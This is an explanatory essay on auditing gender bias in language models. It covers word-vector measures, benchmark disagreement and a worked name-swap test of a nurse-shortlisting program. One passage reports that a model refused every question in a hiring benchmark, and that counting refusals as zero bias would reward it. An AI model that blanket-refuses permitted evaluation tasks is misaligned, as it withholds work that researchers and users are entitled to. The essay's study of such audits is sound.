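Most gender audits compare "he" with "she", a choice that already involves assumptions about what would be just. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) criticises these assumptions from the perspective of queer studies, which examines how societies create and enforce categories of gender and sexuality. Scholars in this field argue that a pair such as "heterosexual" and "homosexual" looks symmetrical but contains a hierarchy, since people defined the first as normal by contrast with the second. Such a pair also makes it hard to represent anyone who fits neither term.

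One of two "myths" that Calado finds in research on word vectors is that bias is categorical, so that a test can detect it as present or absent. This description of the research is not quite right, because WEAT and its successors give graded scores, but the underlying complaint is sound. A single score cannot distinguish denigration from stereotyping or underrepresentation. For example, when rare names end up near unpleasant words, a lack of mentions looks like hostility. A score also cannot show whether an association between "delicate" and women concerns subtlety or weakness. Calado argues that neither association is harmful until someone infers from it that women need to be controlled.

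The other myth is that bias is zero-sum and can be removed by making the two sides equal. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed paired words at equal distances from neutral ones, and other researchers swap gendered words in a text and look for changes in a model's output. Both methods assume that the paired words differ only in gender, but "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" isn't. If a model's output changes when an auditor swaps them, the change may simply reflect this difference in meaning.

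Because WEAT uses a single axis, it can give the same score to words with very different associations. A word with an average cosine of 0.5 with both the female and the male terms has a score s of 0, and so does a word with an average of 0.02 with each. The first might be "parent", which people often use for both women and men, and the second might be a word for nonbinary people that hardly appears in the corpus. An auditor who treats 0 as unbiased would approve of both, although the second could be a sign of underrepresentation. Reporting the two averages separately would reveal the difference, but would not measure how the texts portray nonbinary people. Calado does not propose a measure of this and leaves nonbinary identities to future work.

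Calado recommends using the gender binary rather than abandoning it. One example is to add phrases like "the pretty doctor" to a model's data, which combine a feminine stereotype with a stereotypically male job so that the model will treat the doctor as a woman. This may well lead the model to treat more doctors as women, but it relies on the association between women and prettiness, and the model might still treat a doctor described as "experienced" as a man.

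## How to audit a system without confusing association, meaning and injustice

A hospital uses a program to shortlist applicants for nursing posts and asks an auditor whether the program is biased. The auditor could measure word vectors, question the underlying language model about nurses, or submit CVs to the program. Each method would produce a number, but that number is useful only if the auditor has already decided what it is meant to show. The first two of the seven steps in this procedure therefore come before any measurement.

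### 1. Write down the claim

"The program is biased" could mean that the model's writing associates nurses with women, that the model has a stereotyped concept of a nurse, that the program treats applicants differently, or that the hospital wrongs some applicants by using the program. The auditor should therefore state the claim in a sentence that names the version of the system, the groups, the outcome and the setting.

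For the hospital, that sentence might be "This version of the program shortlists the same nursing CV at different rates under women's and men's names." The claim is about decisions, so no association score can establish it. The auditor and the hospital should also agree in advance what gap would be too small to matter, because it is tempting to set that limit after seeing the result. Suppose they agree on two percentage points.

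### 2. Choose the reference standard

The reference standard is the state that the audit counts as unbiased. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, point out that most measures of bias in language systems assume one without stating it. WEAT, for instance, takes equal association with both groups as its zero. Their own framework, DivDist, requires the auditor to supply the reference as an input. It has three stages:

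s = the strength of the concept's association with each group

p = s divided by its total, so that the shares add up to 1

bias = Σ |pᵢ − p0ᵢ|

Here p0 is the reference share for each group, and the last line adds up the differences between the observed and reference shares.

For text, Bommasani and Liang count three-sentence passages. A passage about a nurse counts towards women if it contains a word from the female list and none from the male list. Suppose 180 passages in a sample of a model's writing count towards women and 60 towards men, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The table compares these shares with three references. The workforce figure is for the United States in 2017, and the figure for the training text is invented.

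| Reference standard | Women, men | Bias | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal association | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | Ties nurses too closely to women |
| Workforce | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.20 | Ties nurses too loosely to women |
| Training text | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.10 | Ties nurses slightly more closely to women than its training text does |

The model's writing is the same in every row, but the verdict reverses between the first row and the second. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so the auditor has to report the direction separately. Which row is relevant depends on the written claim. The training text is the right reference for a claim that training exaggerated a pattern, and the workforce is the right reference for a claim that the model misinforms people about American nurses.

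DivDist also accepts cosines, but these are a poor match for workforce figures. Cosines of 0.45 with the female terms and 0.15 with the male terms would also give a share of 0.75. Raising both by 0.3 would keep their difference the same but lower the share to 0.625. Neither share is a proportion of nurses or sentences, so the auditor can't conclude anything from its distance from 85%.

Changing the reference also let Bommasani and Liang measure bias separately in GPT-2's internal vectors and in the text it generated. Compared with the text GPT-2 had learned from, the vectors were more gender-biased, but the generated text was slightly less so. They also re-examined eight methods for debiasing word vectors. Every method reduced bias on the measure its designers had used, but seven of the eight increased it on DivDist. An auditor checking a vendor's claim to have removed a bias should therefore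 use a measure that the vendor did not optimise.

The reference standard for the hospital's claim is that the same CV gets the same decision under either name. None of the three references in the table suits that claim.

### 3. Pick an instrument suited to the claim

Auditors can choose from dozens of published tests, which may not rank competing models in the same order. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of ten tests run on the same ten frontier models. The tests contain 268 items in total, all about gender and occupations. In Marked Personas, the model describes an imaginary person. In WinoBias, it works out whom a pronoun refers to. In a hiring test the researchers wrote, it must choose between two equally good candidates.

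Two well-known tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, barely distinguished the models, because nearly all the models answered "unknown" or "equal" almost every time. Guey and colleagues report that the other eight tests all detected bias, but their criterion is lenient because it averages the absolute values of the models' scores. That average is above zero even when the scores scatter randomly around zero. On Discrim-Eval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people with different names, the average absolute score was 0.04 but the average score was 0.00. The evidence is stronger for five tests, including the three described above, whose results kept the same overall direction in at least 95% of resamples of their items.

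The rankings did not agree. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.07 across eight tests and nine models. Randomly shuffled rankings agreed at least that well 83% of the time. The scores of four models show how far the tests diverged. Positive scores mean that a model favours men or follows the stereotype (which are different things for nurses), and negative scores mean that it favours women.

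| Model | Marked Personas | WinoBias | Hiring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.65 | 0.00 | Refused |

Mistral Large was the most biased of the ten models on the first two tests and the least biased on the third. GPT-5.2 did best on Marked Personas but strongly favoured women when it had to choose someone to hire. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every hiring question on the grounds that names were not enough to base a decision on. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, since counting them as zero bias would reward a model for not answering.

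Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models in case the original ones were too similar to rank. The reliability of Marked Personas, meaning how closely the results from two halves of its items match across models, rose from 0.39 to 0.71. Agreement between the tests still did not rise above chance, even among these six weaker models alone. They infer that the tests measure different things.

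Noise could still explain part of the disagreement, because some of the tests remained unreliable. BiasLab, which asks models to agree or disagree with mirrored statements, reached a reliability of only 0.22. Even if it measured the same thing as Marked Personas, the expected correlation between their scores would be about 0.40, the square root of the product of their reliabilities (0.71 × 0.22).

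The direction of the scores is better evidence that the tests measure different things. Models mostly followed stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted pronouns, but favoured women when they had to pick a candidate. Social class showed a similar split, with models choosing the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions in the hiring test. The tests' rankings of models by age bias agreed better than chance (W = 0.32), but only seven models were compared, and the result was no longer significant once the researchers left out tests that could barely separate the models.

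The researchers rebuilt all ten tests instead of running the original code, and they invented BiasLab themselves. With nine models, they could have detected strong agreement but not weak agreement. Even so, the results give a buyer no grounds for calling one leading model less biased than another based on a single test. An auditor can use one test to claim that a model shows the kind of bias the test measures, in a given direction.

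For the hospital, a test of free writing could even suggest the wrong direction. The best test would run the screening program itself on a set of CVs, with the hospital's own instructions and settings.

### 4. Report the uncertainty

The tests that Guey and colleagues used had between 12 and 40 items each, which is too few to separate similar models. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many times longer it must be to reach a target reliability R:

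k = R(1 − r) / [ r(1 − R) ]

For Marked Personas, the reliability r is 0.392. To reach a target of 0.8, the test would have to be longer by a factor k of (0.8 × 0.608) / (0.392 × 0.2), or about 6.2, which means about 248 items instead of 40. BiasLab would need about 1,000 items instead of 32, and the hiring test 38 instead of 12. These estimates are rough because the 95% interval for the reliability of Marked Personas runs from −0.20 to 0.97.

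The choice of words adds uncertainty that such an interval leaves out. In January 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025). The study used WEAT to test six public sets of word vectors for ten stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background. It found no significant association between men and work or between women and family in any of the six sets, although that association is one of the best-known WEAT results. Caliskan and colleagues had represented the sexes by first names, whereas the FCA team used words like "he" and "woman". Dwyer and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, and they consider it a flaw in WEAT that nobody can say which list is right.

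Programming decisions can also change an audit's results. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) repeated several published tests of language models and traced some conflicting results to a coding error that retrieved vectors for characters instead of words. A second team had built on the same code. In another case, two scores for GPT-2 changed sign, apparently because the new study kept phrases such as "fried chicken" whole, while the earlier one had shortened them to "chicken". An auditor should publish the word lists and code, repeat the test with at least one other reasonable list, and report both results.

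### 5. Check the meaning

Some of the FCA pilot's clearest findings provide little evidence about stereotypes. WEAT strongly associated socioeconomic background with wealth in five of the six sets of vectors. But the words for socioeconomic background included "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent", so the association partly reflected the similarity between words for wealth. WEAT also associated age with responsibility in several sets, and the words for age included "mature" and "immature". Resnik's contradiction test would have identified these problem words before anyone ran WEAT, because it is contradictory to call someone rich but not wealthy.

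The same check is necessary after an engineer tries to remove a bias. The FCA team applied the subtraction method of Bolukbasi and colleagues for each of the six characteristics in turn, then used each set of vectors to complete 95 analogies. The number of completions they judged biased rose in every set. In GloVe, it rose from 17 to 33. Much of this increase may reflect damage to the vectors. In two sets, for instance, the vectors stopped distinguishing one question from another. After debiasing, GPT-2's vectors produced "uncle" for every analogy about men and women, which the team counted as an error. The vectors from Spacy, a software library, produced "unemployed" for ten of the fifteen analogies about rich and poor, and some of these answers counted as bias.

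Debiasing removed most of the associations that WEAT had found, but a simple classifier could still recover a word's original leaning with more than 77% accuracy for every characteristic and set of vectors. Dwyer and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough and that firms' systems need to be evaluated in their particular context. They did not test any financial product, so the pilot provides no evidence about how customers fare. The FCA presents it as research rather than guidance for firms.

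If the claim is about what texts convey, the auditor also has to establish semantic validity by checking the score against what readers understand. A claim that a model has a stereotyped concept requires tests that change what a text asserts while keeping its words much the same. The hospital's claim is about decisions and needs neither kind of evidence, but the auditor still has to check that the CVs signal only what they are meant to, because a name can suggest class, age or ethnicity as well as sex.

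### 6. Test decisions

Suppose the auditor collects 400 nursing CVs and submits each one twice, once with a woman's first name and once with a man's, changing nothing else. The first names come from twenty pairs, so that the result does not depend on one unusual name. The two names in each pair are about equally common and typical of the same generation. The table shows the program's decisions, which are made up for this example.

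| | Shortlisted under the man's name | Rejected under the man's name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted under the woman's name | 70 | 54 | 124 |
| Rejected under the woman's name | 30 | 246 | 276 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The program shortlisted 124 of the 400 CVs (31%) under women's names and 100 (25%) under men's names, a gap of 6 percentage points. Of the 84 CVs that received different decisions, it shortlisted 54 only under a woman's name and 30 only under a man's. These CVs account for the entire gap, since (54 − 30)/400 is also 6%.

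McNemar's test uses only those 84 pairs. If women's and men's names had the same chance of success, about 42 pairs should favour each. The test statistic is

(54 − 30)² / (54 + 30) = 576 / 84 = 6.86

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.9% of the time (p ≈ 0.009). An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated the CVs as 800 unrelated applications would get a p-value of about 0.06 and might report no significant difference.

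The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Its standard error is

√(84 − 24²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.023

so the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The auditor can report that women's names had an advantage, but cannot be confident that it exceeds the two points agreed at the start. The calculation also assumes that the 400 CVs are independent. If the auditor had made them by lightly editing ten templates, the true uncertainty would be much greater.

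Many language models give slightly different answers to the same input, so some of these 84 pairs might have differed even with identical names. The results therefore don't show that the name decided the outcome for 84 candidates. Submitting each CV twice under the same name would show how often the answers differ without a change of name.

Because only the names differed, the experiment supports the causal claim that changing a man's name to a woman's in these CVs raised the chance of being shortlisted. It doesn't show how the program treats the hospital's actual applicants, whose CVs contain many other signs of gender. Dwyer and colleagues write that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool in 2018 because it was biased against women. The tool had learned from past CVs, mostly from men, to connect words associated with men to technology and employment. A test that changed only the names could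 have missed much of that bias.

The experiment also doesn't show why the names mattered. The program might have a stereotyped concept of a nurse, or the word "nurse" might favour women's names wherever it appears. Or the program might favour women's names for every job, as many models did in the hiring test.

A control in which the stereotyped word appears but does not describe the candidate can help separate these explanations. The auditor takes 400 applications for an accounts post at the same hospital and again submits each under a woman's and a man's name. One version of the CV says that the applicant's previous office was next to the nurses' station, and the other says that it was next to the records room. Both versions describe the same accountant, and neither says that the applicant has been a nurse.

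If the gap between women's and men's names is wider when the CV mentions the nurses' station, the program shows semantic leakage, because the word has affected a decision about somebody it does not describe. If the gap is about six points in both versions, the program probably favours women's names in general. If there is hardly any gap in either version, the advantage seems to depend on the candidate applying for a nursing job. A stereotyped concept would produce that last pattern, but so would a narrower tendency to favour women's names in nursing applications, which the program could have learned from past hiring decisions.

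This control needs more data than the main experiment because it compares two uncertain gaps. With 400 CVs and results as variable as those in the table, the standard error of the difference between the gaps would be about 3 points, so the auditor could easily miss a real difference of 5. The auditor should also replace the records room with other locations in some of the CVs, in case the program responds to something about records.

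### 7. Argue the normative step openly

The four-fifths rule is a common shortcut for judging a gap between groups. Under the version in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example, the ratio is 25/31, or 0.81, so the program just passes. If it had shortlisted 99 CVs under men's names instead of 100, the ratio would have been 0.798, and it would have failed.

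One CV out of 400 is a weak basis for a verdict, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 0.95. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, showed that the rule can often flag fair procedures and pass unfair ones. If an employer chooses four of ten women and three of ten men, for example, the ratio is 0.75 because of a difference of one person. With 100,000 applicants of each sex and rates of 31% and 25%, the difference could not be chance, but the ratio would still pass. The regulation therefore adds that smaller differences may count if they are both statistically and practically significant. So the hospital's ratio of 0.81 does not settle the matter, even under the regulation itself.

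The rule is also designed for comparing real groups of applicants, whose qualifications may differ. The applicants in each matched pair have identical qualifications, so a ratio of 0.81 is harder to excuse here than it would be among real applicants.

In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) distinguish two uses of such statistical tests. Courts use them retrospectively to decide whether a practice deserves further scrutiny, whereas developers may use them as a target when building a model. A developer who adjusted the hospital's program until the ratio reached 0.81 would satisfy the rule without learning why names affected the decisions.

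The rule's official status is also uncertain. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its guidelines on employee selection, which contain the rule. The agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The statute would not change, so employers could still be liable for a procedure that disadvantages a group unless they showed it was job-related and necessary for the business.

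Even if the guidelines change, a threshold cannot supply the moral premise in an argument that the system is unjust. The auditor should write that argument out so that the hospital and the applicants can dispute each part of it. It might run as follows. People with the same record are entitled to the same decision, whatever their sex. The program gave the same records different decisions depending on whether the name was a man's or a woman's. The hospital relies on the program, so it denies some men a decision they are entitled to.

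Someone could challenge the first premise by arguing that some patients need a female nurse for intimate care, though the hospital would then have to explain why this applied to every post. The second premise depends on whether the names signalled only sex. The paired CVs are not enough to support the larger claim that the program contributes to structural injustice by helping to keep men out of nursing. That claim requires records of who applies, who gets appointed and who stays, probably over several years.

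For each kind of evidence, the table lists the claim it can support and a further claim that people often base on it too early.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An association score that survives checks for word frequency and other word lists | The words occur in related contexts in these texts | Readers would notice the association |
| Agreement between the score and readers' judgements | The texts convey the association | The model has a stereotyped concept |
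| A difference from a stated reference standard | The system departs from that standard | The standard is the right one |
| Inferences that follow what a text asserts when the words stay nearly the same | The model represents more than an association | The model uses that representation in decisions |
| A wider name gap when "nurse" appears but does not describe the candidate | The word itself influences decisions | The model lacks a sound concept of a nurse |
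| 54 pairs favouring women's names and 30 favouring men's | Names changed decisions on these CVs | The program treats real applicants differently to the same extent |
| A selection ratio among real applicants | The groups succeed at different rates | The program caused the difference |
| Evidence about decisions, together with a defended moral premise | The hospital's use of the program is unjust | A particular person or institution is to blame |
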